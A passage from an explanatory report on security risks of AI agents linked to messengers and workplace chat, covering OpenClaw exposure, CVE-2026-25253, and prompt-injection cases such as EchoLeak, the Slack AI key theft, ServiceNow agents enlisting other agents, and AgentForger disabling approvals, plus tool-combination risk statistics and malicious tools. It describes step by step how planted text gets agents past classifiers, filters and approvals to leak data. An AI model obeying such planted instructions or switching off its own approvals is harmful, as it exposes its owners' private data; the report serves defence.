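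Meta's own assistant stayed on WhatsApp, and competition authorities objected. Italy's authority ordered Meta in December 2025 to suspend the new terms while it investigated, and the European Commission opened its own case the same month. In March 2026, Meta said it would let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp in Europe for a year if they paid a fee. These disputes are about which companies may offer an assistant on WhatsApp, not what those assistants may do with people's messages.

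The business rule also doesn't cover an OpenClaw agent that signs in through WhatsApp Web, because the agent uses a personal account. However, WhatsApp forbids unauthorised automated use in its general terms and can suspend accounts it suspects of this. An owner who links their own number therefore risks losing access to their chats. With a spare number, they would lose only the agent's account.

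### One computer with all the keys

On a phone, each messenger keeps its keys in its own protected storage, so a flaw in one app doesn't automatically expose the others. An OpenClaw gateway keeps the keys for all its channels on one computer, so HiddenLayer's researchers could collect them together after a single prompt injection.

Ordinary malware can also steal the data stored with an agent. TechRadar's *Here are the OpenClaw security risks you should know about* describes a case, documented by the security company Hudson Rock, in which password-stealing malware also copied an entire OpenClaw configuration file. The file contains keys and tokens for the services the agent uses, so the thief could run a working copy of the agent. Hudson Rock considered this the first known theft of its kind.

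Intruders may not need malware if the gateway's control panel, a web page where the owner changes settings and reads conversations, is open to the internet. In January 2026, professional security tester Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of exposed OpenClaw servers with a quick search. According to Krebs on Security (2026), he warned that an outsider could read the complete configuration of a badly set-up installation, including every credential, and download months of private messages and attachments from all connected platforms.

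An intruder could also write to the owner's contacts in the owner's name or change what the owner sees. For example, if Marta relies on her agent to summarize her messages, someone controlling the gateway could remove a bank's fraud warning from the summary, and she would have little reason to check the original messages.

O'Reilly found that the operator of one agent had left the credentials for linking a Signal device in a public control panel. According to CyberInsider's *Signal president warns AI agents are making encryption irrelevant*, anyone who found the page could pair their own device with the account and read its messages. Signal's encryption would not have prevented this, because a linked device can decrypt the account's messages.

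One cause was a login shortcut that made the gateway trust connections from its own computer. Some owners put a reverse proxy, a program that passes on requests from the internet, in front of the gateway, which made those requests look local. In 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, O'Reilly said that none of the flaws he found were new and that experienced developers make the same mistakes. He also praised Steinberger for starting on fixes immediately.

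Around the same time, Censys, a company that scans the internet for reachable computers, counted more than 21,000 public OpenClaw installations. Many used plain HTTP, which doesn't encrypt the connection. In February 2026, another security company, SecurityScorecard, counted more than 40,000. The companies used different methods, so the difference doesn't show how quickly the number grew. Many of these gateways require a token or password, so a public address doesn't mean that anyone can get in. Both counts are from the first weeks of OpenClaw's popularity and are a poor guide to the number exposed at the end of the year.

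### CVE-2026-25253

In January 2026, the security researcher Mav Levin disclosed CVE-2026-25253, a flaw with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. It affected even gateways that strangers couldn't reach from the internet, and the attacker only had to get the owner to click a link.

The owner's browser stores a token that identifies the owner to the gateway. The attacker's link opened the real control panel but set it to connect to the attacker's server, and the panel sent the token there without the owner's confirmation. The attacker's web page could then connect to the gateway from the owner's browser through a WebSocket, a two-way connection between a web page and a server. The gateway didn't check which website had opened the connection. A firewall that blocked outside connections didn't help, because the request came from the owner's browser.

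With the token, the attacker had the same control over the gateway as the owner and could run commands on the computer. The attack didn't involve the language model, so a model that resists prompt injection wouldn't have stopped it. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29. A stolen token may still work after the update, so an owner who might have clicked such a link before updating should also replace the gateway token.

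TechRadar advises against opening the gateway's port to the internet. Owners who want to reach it while travelling can use a VPN or an SSH tunnel, which let in only their own devices. The Dutch data protection authority advised organisations not to use experimental agents such as OpenClaw on systems with sensitive or regulated data.

Other services can also expose an agent's keys. Four days after opening, Moltbook, the social network for agents, exposed a database with 1.5 million agent API keys, more than 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private messages. An agent's key could have been in that database even if its owner had secured their own gateway.

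### What a thief gets and how to cancel it

The value of a stolen key depends on the channel and the kind of account the agent uses. The intruder may also have the gateway's transcripts, which can contain older messages that the key doesn't give access to.

| Stolen key | What the intruder can do | How the owner cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram bot token | Read new messages to the bot and write as the bot | Ask BotFather for a new token, which disables the old one |
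| Telegram full login | Read the history of ordinary chats and write as the owner | End the session in Telegram's list of devices |
| Signal or WhatsApp session linked to a personal account | Read incoming messages and write as the owner | Remove the device under "Linked devices" on the phone |
| Signal account with its own number | Read messages to the agent and write as the agent | Register the number again on a clean device |
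| Slack bot or user token | Read and post within the token's scopes | Revoke the token or remove the app from the workspace |
| Teams bot secret | Act as the bot within its permissions | Delete the secret in Microsoft's admin portal and create a new one |
| Twilio credentials | Place calls, send texts and read texts to the rented number | Replace the account's token and delete any stolen API keys |
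| Model provider's API key | Use the model at the owner's expense | Delete the key in the provider's settings |

Changing a password often isn't enough, because many of these keys keep working after the change. The owner should first take the gateway offline and then cancel the keys from a different device. Otherwise, an intruder who still controls the computer can copy any new keys. The owner should also check each messenger's device list for unfamiliar entries, since someone with access to the account may have linked their own device.

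Cancelling the keys for eight channels means visiting up to eight services while the intruder may already be using the keys. Keeping a list of the agent's accounts somewhere other than the gateway's computer makes this much faster. Cancelling the keys doesn't recover messages that the intruder has already copied. If Marta's gateway had stored the group chat, she would also have to tell Elif that a stranger may know about her stay in hospital, even though the message disappeared from their phones long ago.

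## Agents in Slack, Teams and other workplace chat

Marta's agent has one owner, but a company's agent may take requests from hundreds of employees with different jobs and access to different files. OpenAI began offering such agents in April 2026. A team builds an agent once and uses it together in ChatGPT or Slack, according to OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*. The agent can respond to every message in a Slack channel or only when someone mentions it.

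Workplace chat is also connected to documents, support tickets and code. A Slack message can lead an agent to open a contract, change a ticket or, if the agent can run code, run a command on a company computer.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. The programmer Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. The same folder held the billing file. When a customer told the compiler to save output under that file's name, it overwrote the billing records.

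A shared agent can make the same mistake. Suppose Ines, a company's head of human resources, builds an agent to answer questions about leave and expenses. She connects it to Google Drive through her own account and adds it to a Slack channel for all staff. Drive also contains a plan to close one of the teams, and only Ines and the directors can open it.

Jonas, a junior member of that team, asks the agent whether there is anything he should know before booking leave for March. The agent searches Drive for his team's name and finds the plan. Drive opens the file because the agent is using Ines's account. The agent then tells Jonas, in front of the whole channel, that his team will close in February.

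Slack correctly checked that Jonas could post in the channel, and Drive correctly checked that Ines could open the file, but nothing checked whether Jonas could open it. He didn't have to trick the agent. A colleague who suspected that such a plan existed could get the agent to paste the text by asking for it by name. As with Tom's question about Marta's Thursday, the plan could have stayed private only if the model had declined to share it.

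### Whose permissions the agent uses

One remedy is to have the agent work with the permissions of the person asking. The data company Alation's *Security and permissions* describes this approach for its Slack assistant. Each employee first links their Slack identity to their Alation account, and the assistant makes all their requests under that account. Two people can therefore get different answers to the same question. If Ines's agent worked this way, Jonas could not use it to open the plan in Drive.

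OpenAI's workspace agents can use each person's own account for connected apps in ChatGPT, but generally not in Slack. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) says this is because Slack can't pause a run while the user logs in. Alation avoids the problem by having people log in beforehand, so the obstacle isn't inherent in Slack. For now, every app connected to an OpenAI agent in Slack has to use a shared connection.

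That connection can run through the builder's own account, as Ines's did, or through a service account, which belongs to the agent rather than a person. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* recommends a service account with only the access the agent needs. It warns that people using the agent may otherwise be able to see data and take actions through the builder's account. With a service account limited to the leave and expense rules, Ines's agent couldn't have found the plan. But the account's access has to be limited to what the least trusted person in the channel is allowed to see and do. If the directors also want to ask an agent about the plan, they need a second agent.

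| Account the agent uses | What Jonas can get from the agent | What an attacker's planted text can reach |
|---|---|---|
| The asker's own | Files he could open himself | Files that whoever is asking can open |
| The builder's | Files that Ines can open | Files that Ines can open |
| A service account | Files that the account can open | Files that the account can open |

Even an agent that uses the asker's permissions can reveal too much. If a director asks it in a channel about a confidential plan, everyone in that channel can read the reply. The agent may also draw on Slack channels the asker has never joined. PromptQL's *How to Build a Customer-Facing Slack Bot Securely* points out that Slack's permission scopes can't by themselves limit a bot to the asker's channels, so the bot's developer has to add that check.

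Limiting an agent to the asker's permissions also gives little protection against planted instructions. An agent that follows them becomes a confused deputy, misusing the asker's authority on behalf of whoever wrote the text. Slack AI, Microsoft 365 Copilot and ServiceNow's agents all worked with the asker's permissions, and researchers extracted confidential data from each.

### Planted text in Slack AI and Copilot

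Slack AI answers employees' questions about the messages in their workspace. In August 2024, PromptArmor showed how a member of the workspace could use it to steal a secret from a private channel. The attacker created a public channel with nobody else in it and posted instructions for Slack AI there. If someone asked about a certain API key, Slack AI was to reply with a fake error message and a link for logging in again, with the real key in the link's address.

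The victim had saved the key in a private channel and later asked Slack AI for it. Slack AI searches all public channels, including those the asker hasn't joined, so it found the attacker's message as well as the victim's and displayed the attacker's link. If the victim clicked it, the key went to the attacker's server. According to PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, the answer cited only the victim's message, which made the attack hard to trace.

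Slack first replied that the evidence was insufficient and that all members could search public channels by design. Slack was right about public channels, which explained how the attacker's text got in, but its reply did not explain how a private key could leak. Slack announced a patch a day after PromptArmor published its findings, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*.

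The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot required neither an account at the victim's company nor a click on a link. Copilot answers questions using an employee's email and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack, discovered by the security company Aim Security, got past one safeguard after another:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The instructions read like an ordinary request to the recipient, so Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections doesn't catch them.
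2. The employee later asks Copilot about a project. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, follows the instructions and writes confidential details into a web address in its answer.
3. Copilot's output filter removes ordinary links but misses a format in which the address is on a separate line.
4. The address belongs to an image, which the chat window loads automatically. The window blocks images from unknown sites, so the attacker routes the request through a permitted Microsoft Teams address. Teams then requests the image from the attacker's server and delivers the data with the request.

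The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would at most have noticed a broken image. Aim Security reported the problem in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and disclosed it in June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gives it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

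PromptArmor used a prompt injection to get a key out of Slack AI in 2024. This was before EchoLeak, which Reddy and Gujral call the first known case of a prompt injection extracting data from an AI system in commercial use. Both thefts happened only in researchers' tests. EchoLeak was more dangerous because the victim only had to use Copilot normally. Microsoft and Slack fixed the reported routes, but the general method still works where software opens links by itself, as it did in PromptArmor's link-preview test.

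### A ticket that enlisted other agents

Companies use ServiceNow to manage IT requests and other internal work. Its agents can pass tasks to each other, and in November 2025 the security company AppOmni described how an attacker could exploit this. Aaron Costello, who led the research, used two tickets. The first contained information that a low-level test user couldn't access. That user wrote the second ticket and used its description to instruct any agent reading it to copy the first ticket's description into the second. If the agent couldn't do this itself, it was to look for other agents that could.

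An administrator then triggered an agent that categorised tickets. That agent could only read and summarise them, so ServiceNow's software found another agent that could edit records. Agents there normally run with the permissions of the person who started them, in this case the administrator. With those permissions, the second agent copied the confidential text into the low-level user's ticket, where the user could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to send data out by email.

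ServiceNow told Costello that the agents had behaved as intended, and *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (The Hacker News, 2025) quotes Costello as agreeing that "it isn't a bug in the AI". By default, agents that a company publishes to the same chat interface join one team and can discover each other, but administrators can change this. ServiceNow clarified its documentation and emailed customers about the risk. Agent discovery was still on by default in early 2026, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, and Costello thinks companies should have to turn it on themselves.

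ServiceNow is right that no permission check failed, since the administrator could read the first ticket and edit the second. But the access rule on the first ticket was meant to keep its text from people like the low-level user. Few companies would expect a default setting to bypass that protection, so Costello's proposal seems reasonable.

AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, but its main recommendations use ServiceNow's own settings. It recommends running tools that edit records or send email in supervised mode, where a person reviews each action. This removes some of the automation companies want from agents. A company can also divide its agents into teams, so that an agent reading tickets from all employees can't call on one that edits records. That wouldn't prevent an injection, but it limits the attacker to one team's tools.

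### A link that built an agent

In July 2026, Zenity Labs published an attack that created a new agent in the victim's name. Employees normally use OpenAI's workspace agent builder to describe an agent, connect its apps and decide which actions need approval. Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 1* reports that the builder also accepted instructions in a web address and carried them out as soon as the page loaded. An attacker could email an employee a genuine chatgpt.com link containing all the instructions for a malicious agent. The attack worked if the employee was logged in, had access to workspace agents and had already connected at least one app, such as Outlook.

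After the employee clicked, the builder attached the accounts the employee had already connected, turned off the approval requirement for Outlook and scheduled the agent to run every five minutes. On each run, the agent searched the employee's inbox for messages from the attacker with subjects that began with "TASK", did what the messages asked and emailed back the results. The agent kept running even if the employee closed the page.

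Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 2* describes the tasks its researchers then gave their agent. The agent found a term sheet for an acquisition, a board presentation with planned job cuts and a list of employees' pay. It also collected passwords from Slack messages and messaged colleagues on Teams in the employee's name, asking them to confirm their login on a fake Microsoft page.

Zenity Labs reported the flaw on 4 June, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June. OpenAI removed the part of the web address that carried the instructions and detected no abuse, according to *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The second cause Zenity Labs identified was that the builder could turn off approvals if instructed to. Approvals give little protection if the same text that misleads an agent can also disable them. It would be safer if a person had to change that setting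 by hand.

### Guests, shared channels and public forms

The attacker in the Slack AI case needed an account in the company's workspace. Many companies give outsiders such access by inviting guests or sharing channels with other companies, which Slack and Teams both allow. If an agent reads a channel shared with a supplier, the supplier's employees can write text that the agent will process, and so can anyone who has taken over one of their accounts.

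Information can also leak to outsiders. PromptQL gives the example of a support bot that might repeat an internal discussion about contract loopholes in a channel the company shares with its biggest client. PromptQL recommends holding every reply until an employee approves it. This would prevent most such leaks, but clients who ask questions outside working hours would have to wait for a reply. OpenAI advises builders who use their personal account for an agent in Slack to keep the agent in trusted channels with only company employees.

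Some outsiders can reach an agent without joining the company's chat. Many companies have web forms that turn a stranger's enquiry into a case in Salesforce, the customer database. *Pwn the Enterprise* reports finding hundreds of such forms with Google searches. In one of its attacks, a sales employee asked Salesforce's Einstein assistant about recent cases, and instructions in one of them made Einstein change the email addresses of all the contacts. Messages to customers then went through the attacker's mail server. Only companies that had enabled an additional action for Einstein were vulnerable. In another attack, a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking software projects, made the coding agent Cursor give away a developer's secret keys.

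### What administrators can control

In Slack, an administrator or the person installing an app has to approve every scope it requests, as the Slack engineer Ussery (2026) explains. Companies can reserve this decision for administrators. Slack's *Less Is More* describes a closer review for Marketplace apps that request access to message histories, with additional scrutiny if they also use AI. An employee who connects OpenClaw creates a private app, which doesn't go through the Marketplace, so the company has to judge the 23 scopes itself. According to PromptQL's summary, Slack advises always allowing low-risk scopes, such as posting messages, and manually reviewing access to channel histories.

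In May 2025, Slack also announced that commercial apps outside the Marketplace can request message history only once a minute and get at most 15 messages each time. Apps that a company builds for its own use are exempt, so the limits don't affect a private OpenClaw app.

Slack's own AI features have separate settings. Administrators can exclude files from Slack AI's answers, which PromptArmor recommended in 2024 because an employee might upload a document containing hidden instructions. Channel restrictions for the features require the Enterprise+ plan and are off until an administrator turns them on, according to Adversa AI's *Slack AI Agent Security Risks*. By default, the assistant can send messages and edit shared documents without asking for approval each time.

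Teams administrators can block apps or allow them only for certain employees. A bot in a Teams channel receives only the messages that mention it, unless someone has granted its app permission to read the whole channel. For Copilot, Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft added options to keep outside messages out of its answers in some contexts. Excluding those messages would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would also keep Copilot from using a customer's email when an employee asks about it.

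OpenAI lets administrators decide who may build agents, who may publish them, and who may publish agents with shared connections. Workspace agents are off by default for Enterprise customers. A person must approve actions that change or send something, unless the builder changes this setting. Builders can also add constraints, such as letting an agent email only company addresses. A constraint limits the requests an agent can make to an app, but doesn't filter the data the app returns. If Ines had blocked searches for the word "closure", the agent could still have found the plan by searching for the team's name.

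Logs help a company find out what an agent has done. Slack's audit logs, available on its Enterprise plans, record events such as the installation of an app. Microsoft's Purview records when employees used Copilot and which files it accessed. OpenAI logs the agent's runs and its calls to connected apps, and says that 99% of events appear within 30 minutes. An agent that runs every five minutes, like the one Zenity created, could complete about six runs in that time, so these logs are better for investigating an attack than for stopping it.

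A company can't rely on its own network logs to show that an agent has leaked data. In ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, hidden instructions in an email made the agent send data from the user's Gmail inbox to an attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the request carrying the data came from the research agent's servers, so it might not appear in the company's records. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded every time in their controlled tests.

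### Agents the company doesn't know about

An employee can also install a personal agent on a work computer and send it tasks from Telegram or WhatsApp. The agent can then open company files without connecting to Slack or Teams, so administrators' settings in those apps don't affect it. *DTEX warns Telegram & WhatsApp AI agents risk exfiltration* (Salivio, 2026) describes an advisory on OpenClaw and two related programs, NemoClaw and NanoClaw, from DTEX, which sells software for detecting insider risks. These agents can read local files and connected network drives with the employee's permissions, and send data to outside services. No malware is involved, so the activity can look like the employee's normal work.

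DTEX's investigators found signs of these agents on the computers themselves: long-running programs, connections to AI companies' servers, and credentials in the commands that started programs. In one case, the command also included the instruction the agent had received from a messaging app. In such cases, investigators can see what someone asked the agent to do, which network monitoring may not reveal.

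Running an agent in a container, which isolates it from the rest of the computer, sometimes made it easier to detect. The tools that start and manage the container left traces, while an agent installed directly could look like an ordinary background program. A container doesn't protect files the employee shares with it.

According to DTEX, 73% of organisations worry that unauthorised AI use is creating hidden ways for data to leave the organisation. DTEX advises companies to monitor how agents use credentials, which files they can actually access, what instructions employees give them, and what the agents do. This monitoring may also expose private messages if an employee uses the same agent for personal tasks.

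An attacker who takes over the employee's Telegram account could give the agent orders, as in Okta's test, and have it search the work computer for company files. Locking the employee's company account might not stop this, because the orders arrive through Telegram and some of the files are already on the computer.

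## How risk grows with the number and combination of tools

The personal agents that DTEX found on work computers could leak company files because they could both read them and send data out. An agent with only one of these abilities would have been much less dangerous but much less useful.

Adding a tool can increase an agent's risk in three ways. It can expose the agent to text written by strangers, give a hijacked agent another action to misuse, and put another program on the owner's computer. The model also reads that program's description, so the owner has to trust whoever wrote the code and the description.

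These effects vary a lot between tools. A calendar tool lets anyone who can send an invitation send text to the model, and a hijacked agent could use it to delete appointments. A payment tool brings in little outside text, but its misuse is expensive. Even a tool that converts miles to kilometres may have code that is able to read the owner's files. The effect of a new tool also depends on which tools the agent already has.

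### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, described how an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads content the attacker could have written, and can send information out. The attacker can plant instructions in that content that make the agent send out the private data. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this attack.

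A combination of tools can let an attacker steal data even when each tool works as intended. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) uses an example that the security company Snyk reported. An agent has two MCP servers, one that fetches web pages and one that converts files into a simple text format. The user asks for a summary of a web page that contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them, opens a private file with the converter and sends the contents to the attacker over the network. Every action in the log would be permitted, so someone reading it would have to look at the order of the actions to recognise the theft.

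A single MCP server can also provide the whole combination. Willison's example is GitHub's official server, which could read public comments from anyone, open private code and publish that code in proposed changes. He thinks there are almost limitless ways to send data out, since a web request, an image or a link can carry it.

One messenger is also enough for an attack if the agent uses the owner's personal account. Marta's WhatsApp contains private conversations, anyone who has her number can write to her, and the agent can send messages. An attacker could use these alone to get the agent to send them a door code that a friend once sent her. A Telegram bot that accepts only Marta's messages exposes less, because it can't see her other chats and gets a stranger's text only if she forwards or quotes it.

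The trifecta describes data theft, but other kinds of harm require fewer conditions. SafeBreach's researchers opened smart windows through Gemini, and Zenity's researchers got Atlas to place an order on Amazon. Neither attack required the attacker to receive private data, so an owner who blocks every way of sending data out would still be exposed to such attacks.

Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta entirely. Companies usually fixed earlier flaws by closing the route through which their own product leaked data, but they can't do this for tools that a user has combined. His advice is hard to follow with a personal assistant, since an agent that reads and answers email already has all three abilities. He also wrote in June 2025 that an attacker could "easily" trick such an agent. That no longer fairly describes the most resistant models, but the combination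 still makes theft possible if an attack gets past one of them.

### Counting the routes

Hostile text that enters through one channel can make the agent send data out through the same channel or any other. The number of routes is the number of channels that text can enter through multiplied by the number that data can leave through. An agent that uses only Telegram has one route, while an agent that uses a phone line, Signal, Telegram and Slack has 4 × 4 = 16.

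In four of these routes, the data leaves through the same channel the text came in on. The other twelve connect different channels. For example, a message in a shared Slack channel could make the agent call a number and read out something from Signal. A fifth channel would add nine routes, bringing the total to 25.

This counts possibilities and says nothing about how likely any of them is. In the earlier estimate for Claude Opus 5, where each attack had a 0.2% chance of success, five attacks a year meant about a 1% chance that at least one would succeed. If each of four channels brings in five attacks a year, the agent faces 20, which gives:

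1 − 0.998^20 ≈ 0.039

The chance rises to about 4%, which is roughly a fourfold increase rather than a sixteenfold one, because an attacker needs only one working outlet and three more don't make the model more likely to obey a planted instruction. Channels also differ in how much hostile text they bring in. A public phone number will probably attract more than a Slack workspace with ten colleagues.

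The count of routes is more useful to an owner who wants to keep data from leaving. If Marta stops the agent from sending anything through Slack, she removes four of the sixteen routes, but an attacker who writes to the agent in Slack can still get data out by phone, Signal or Telegram.

### Pynt's 281 configurations

Pynt (2025), a company that sells security for APIs and AI agents, published the best-known figures on how risk grows as people add MCP servers. Its chief security scientist, Golan Yosef, examined 281 popular MCP setups from public documentation and open-source agent frameworks. He checked whether each one processed input from untrusted sources, such as web pages, emails or Slack messages, and whether it allowed a sensitive action, such as changing files or running code.

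Pynt reported that 13% accepted untrusted input, 72% allowed at least one sensitive action and 9% did both. It labelled a system "high risk" if both traits were present, even on different servers. By this definition, Pynt put the risk at 36% for two servers, 52% for three and 92% for ten.

The published shares make it possible to check these figures. Let u be the share of servers that accept untrusted input, s the share that allow a sensitive action and b the share that do both. If someone picks n servers at random, and each pick is independent of the others, the chance that both traits are present is:

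P(n) = 1 − (1 − u)^n − (1 − s)^n + (1 − u − s + b)^n

The formula starts at 100% and subtracts the chance that no server accepts untrusted input, then the chance that none allows a sensitive action. Both subtractions include the sets with neither trait, so the last term adds those back once. For two servers, this gives 1 − 0.87² − 0.28² + 0.24², or about 22%, well below Pynt's 36%.

| Number of servers | Pynt's figure | Formula with the shares as Pynt describes them | Formula if the three shares are separate groups |
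|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 22% | 36% |
| 3 | 52% | 33% | 52% |
| 5 | Over 70% | 50% | 71% |
| 10 | 92% | 75% | 92% |

According to *MCP Poses Security Risks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Yosef didn't disclose how he calculated the estimates. The last column shows a possible explanation, based on the assumption that 13% of servers only accept untrusted input, 72% only allow sensitive actions, and another 9% do both. In total, 22% would then accept untrusted input and 81% would allow sensitive actions, and with these values the formula reproduces all of Pynt's figures.

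A match this close is unlikely to be a coincidence, though Pynt hasn't confirmed the explanation. Either the shares are separate groups and Pynt described them misleadingly, or they overlap and its risk figures are too high. The difference is 19 percentage points for three servers and 17 for ten.

Even if correct, the 92% is the chance that a randomly chosen set of servers contains both traits, not the probability of an attack. Pynt calls it an "exploitation risk" in its blog, and VentureBeat changed this to a "92% probability of exploitation". An attacker still has to get a hostile text to the agent, and the model has to follow it. At five attacks a year, as in the single-channel example above, the chance of a successful one would be 92% of 1%, or about 0.9%.

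Owners don't choose their tools at random either, so the number of MCP servers is a poor guide to risk. Marta's OpenClaw agent has a browser and a command line, which give it both traits before she adds any server. Another owner's agent might have ten servers that only look things up in a trusted dictionary and still have neither trait.

Pynt also observed attacks in working systems. In one, a crafted email led an agent to run code, because the owner had combined an email plugin with a code interpreter. In another, a Slack message led to commands being run in a terminal. These cases show more convincingly than the percentages that harmless-looking tools can be dangerous together, but not how often such attacks succeed.

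### A stricter census

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, studied a much larger collection of 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers. They looked for tools that an attacker could use for one of three steps: bringing in outside text, reading private data or sending data out. A language model first classified each tool from its description, and three people checked the results. The team then had an agent use the tools that looked risky to test what they could do.

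Only 1,062 of the 5,666 tools that had looked risky passed this test. The team found 487 tools that brought in outside text, 406 that read private data and 190 that sent data out. Such tools appeared on 27.2% of the servers. This is far below Pynt's 72%, partly because Pynt counted any sensitive action, including changing files, while Zhao and colleagues counted only tools that worked in practice and did something an attacker needs to steal data.

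Only two of the 12,230 tools could do all three steps alone, so an owner who checked each tool separately would rarely find one that could carry out a complete attack. But there are about 37.6 million ways to choose one tool for each step (487 × 406 × 190). No agent has all of these tools, so this is again a count of possible combinations, but checking tools one at a time still misses most of the danger.

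### When agents have many real tools

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, tested how agents behave with powerful permissions. They gave the agents 122 tools through ten real MCP servers, covering email, Notion, local files, databases and cloud servers, among others. A language model wrote 100 ordinary requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each, and 50 malicious ones, which included a plausible reason to make them seem part of the task.

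The team paired each ordinary request with five randomly chosen malicious ones, which gave 500 attack cases for each model in each setting. In one setting, known as ReAct, the agent decided on each action after seeing the result of the last one. In the other, it wrote a complete plan before it started.

| Model | Attack success, step by step | Attack success, plan first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
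| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

Planning first helped three of the four models, probably because a planted instruction is easier to recognise when it doesn't fit an existing plan. But planning can also make an agent worse at handling surprises in ordinary tasks. The models often asked for confirmation before an irreversible step such as deleting data, and attacks that only tampered with someone's work, for example by marking unfinished tasks as done, usually succeeded more often.

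The rates are much higher than those in Anthropic's comparison, and they shouldn't be read as the rates for the best models at the end of 2026. Zhang and colleagues built the attacks to be convincing and tested no additional defences, and GPT-5 dates from August 2025. In a pilot for *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), the newer GPT-5.2 read all 20 planted instructions and followed none. That pilot used different attacks and was small. If such attacks actually succeeded 10% of the time, 20 independent attempts would still all fail about 12% of the time.

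The test also doesn't show that having many tools caused the high rates, because the team never repeated the attacks with fewer tools. The team limited each malicious request to at most two servers, reasoning that attackers prefer short, efficient paths. This suggests that a large collection of tools helps an attacker mainly because it is more likely to include the one or two that the attack needs.

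### Tools with malicious code

An owner who avoids every risky combination of tools can still install one written by an attacker. When the agent calls that tool for an ordinary task, the tool's code can do the damage without tricking the model into doing anything unusual. A model that resists prompt injection gives no protection against this.

A malicious unit converter could return the correct number of kilometres and also copy the file containing the owner's passwords. The tool usually receives only the part of the conversation that the agent passes to it, but it can have the same access to files as the agent, including the agent's memory and saved credentials.

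*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily an attacker could produce such tools with a language model. It listed 13 kinds of malicious behaviour, including stealing files, deleting memories, encrypting the disk and using the owner's graphics card for someone else's computations. A program prompted a coding model to write a tool with one of these behaviours, checked whether the tool worked and differed from earlier ones, and sent it back for another attempt if it failed either check.

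The team used AI models to produce 1,300 malicious tools. The average cost of a working tool ranged from about 1.3 cents with GPT-4o to 3.3 cents with Claude Opus 4.6, although their developers train these models to refuse harmful requests. Even at the higher price, 1,300 tools would cost about $43. The team also hid malicious functions in 5,727 real tools, which still served their original purpose.

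Hu and colleagues then ran ordinary malware scanners and scanners made for agent tools on the results. The scanners missed many malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones. This is a serious problem for the marketplaces where people find tools. One of them, SkillsMP, gathered more than 934,000 add-ons within months of its launch. Checking each for just one minute would take one person almost eight years of full-time work.

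*MalTool* shows that mass-producing malicious tools is cheap, but not how many attackers have published or how many people install them. VentureBeat describes a real case involving postmark-mcp, an add-on for sending email. In version 1.0.16, someone added a single line of code that secretly sent a copy of every outgoing email to an outside address. The copies could include invoices, internal memos and password resets. Carefully checking an earlier version before installing it would not have revealed that line, so owners also have to trust each update.

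Attackers have also used ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw add-ons, called skills. Straiker, a company that sells security for AI agents, reports that malicious skills there emptied people's cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers promoted the skills to other agents on Moltbook. Straiker classed about 5% of the ClawHub skills it analysed as openly malicious or dangerous in a less clear-cut way.

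This kind of risk grows with the number of add-ons alone, because one bad add-on is enough. If someone installed ten skills at random and each had a 5% chance of being dangerous, the chance of getting at least one dangerous skill would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The real figure is probably lower for owners who choose well-known skills, and Straiker's 5% includes doubtful cases.

### Honest tools with flaws

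A tool can be dangerous even if its author means well. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) used automated scanners to check 222 open-source MCP servers for known kinds of coding mistakes and found at least one in 191 of them (86%). The scanners examined the code without running it, so the figure doesn't show how many of the mistakes an attacker could exploit.

A study at Queen's University in Canada, which VentureBeat cites, found general vulnerabilities in only 7.2% of 1,899 servers. The two teams evidently counted different things as a weakness, and neither figure is a reliable estimate of how many servers are unsafe. VentureBeat also mentions a critical flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects to MCP servers and had been downloaded more than 500,000 times. The flaw allowed a malicious server to run commands on the user's computer when mcp-remote connected to it.

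A flawed tool adds risk if an attacker can get the agent to call it, even if the owner rarely uses it. Each tool also needs updates. An owner with thirty add-ons from thirty authors has to keep track of flaws in all of them, which is much harder than keeping one program up to date.

### Descriptions that influence the agent's choice

When several installed tools could do the same job, the model chooses between them mostly by their names and descriptions. Developers write these for their own tools and can exaggerate. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan et al., 2025) measured how much this helps a tool get chosen. Models could choose among five suitable tools for tasks such as getting a weather forecast, so each tool would get about 20% of the requests if the model had no preference.

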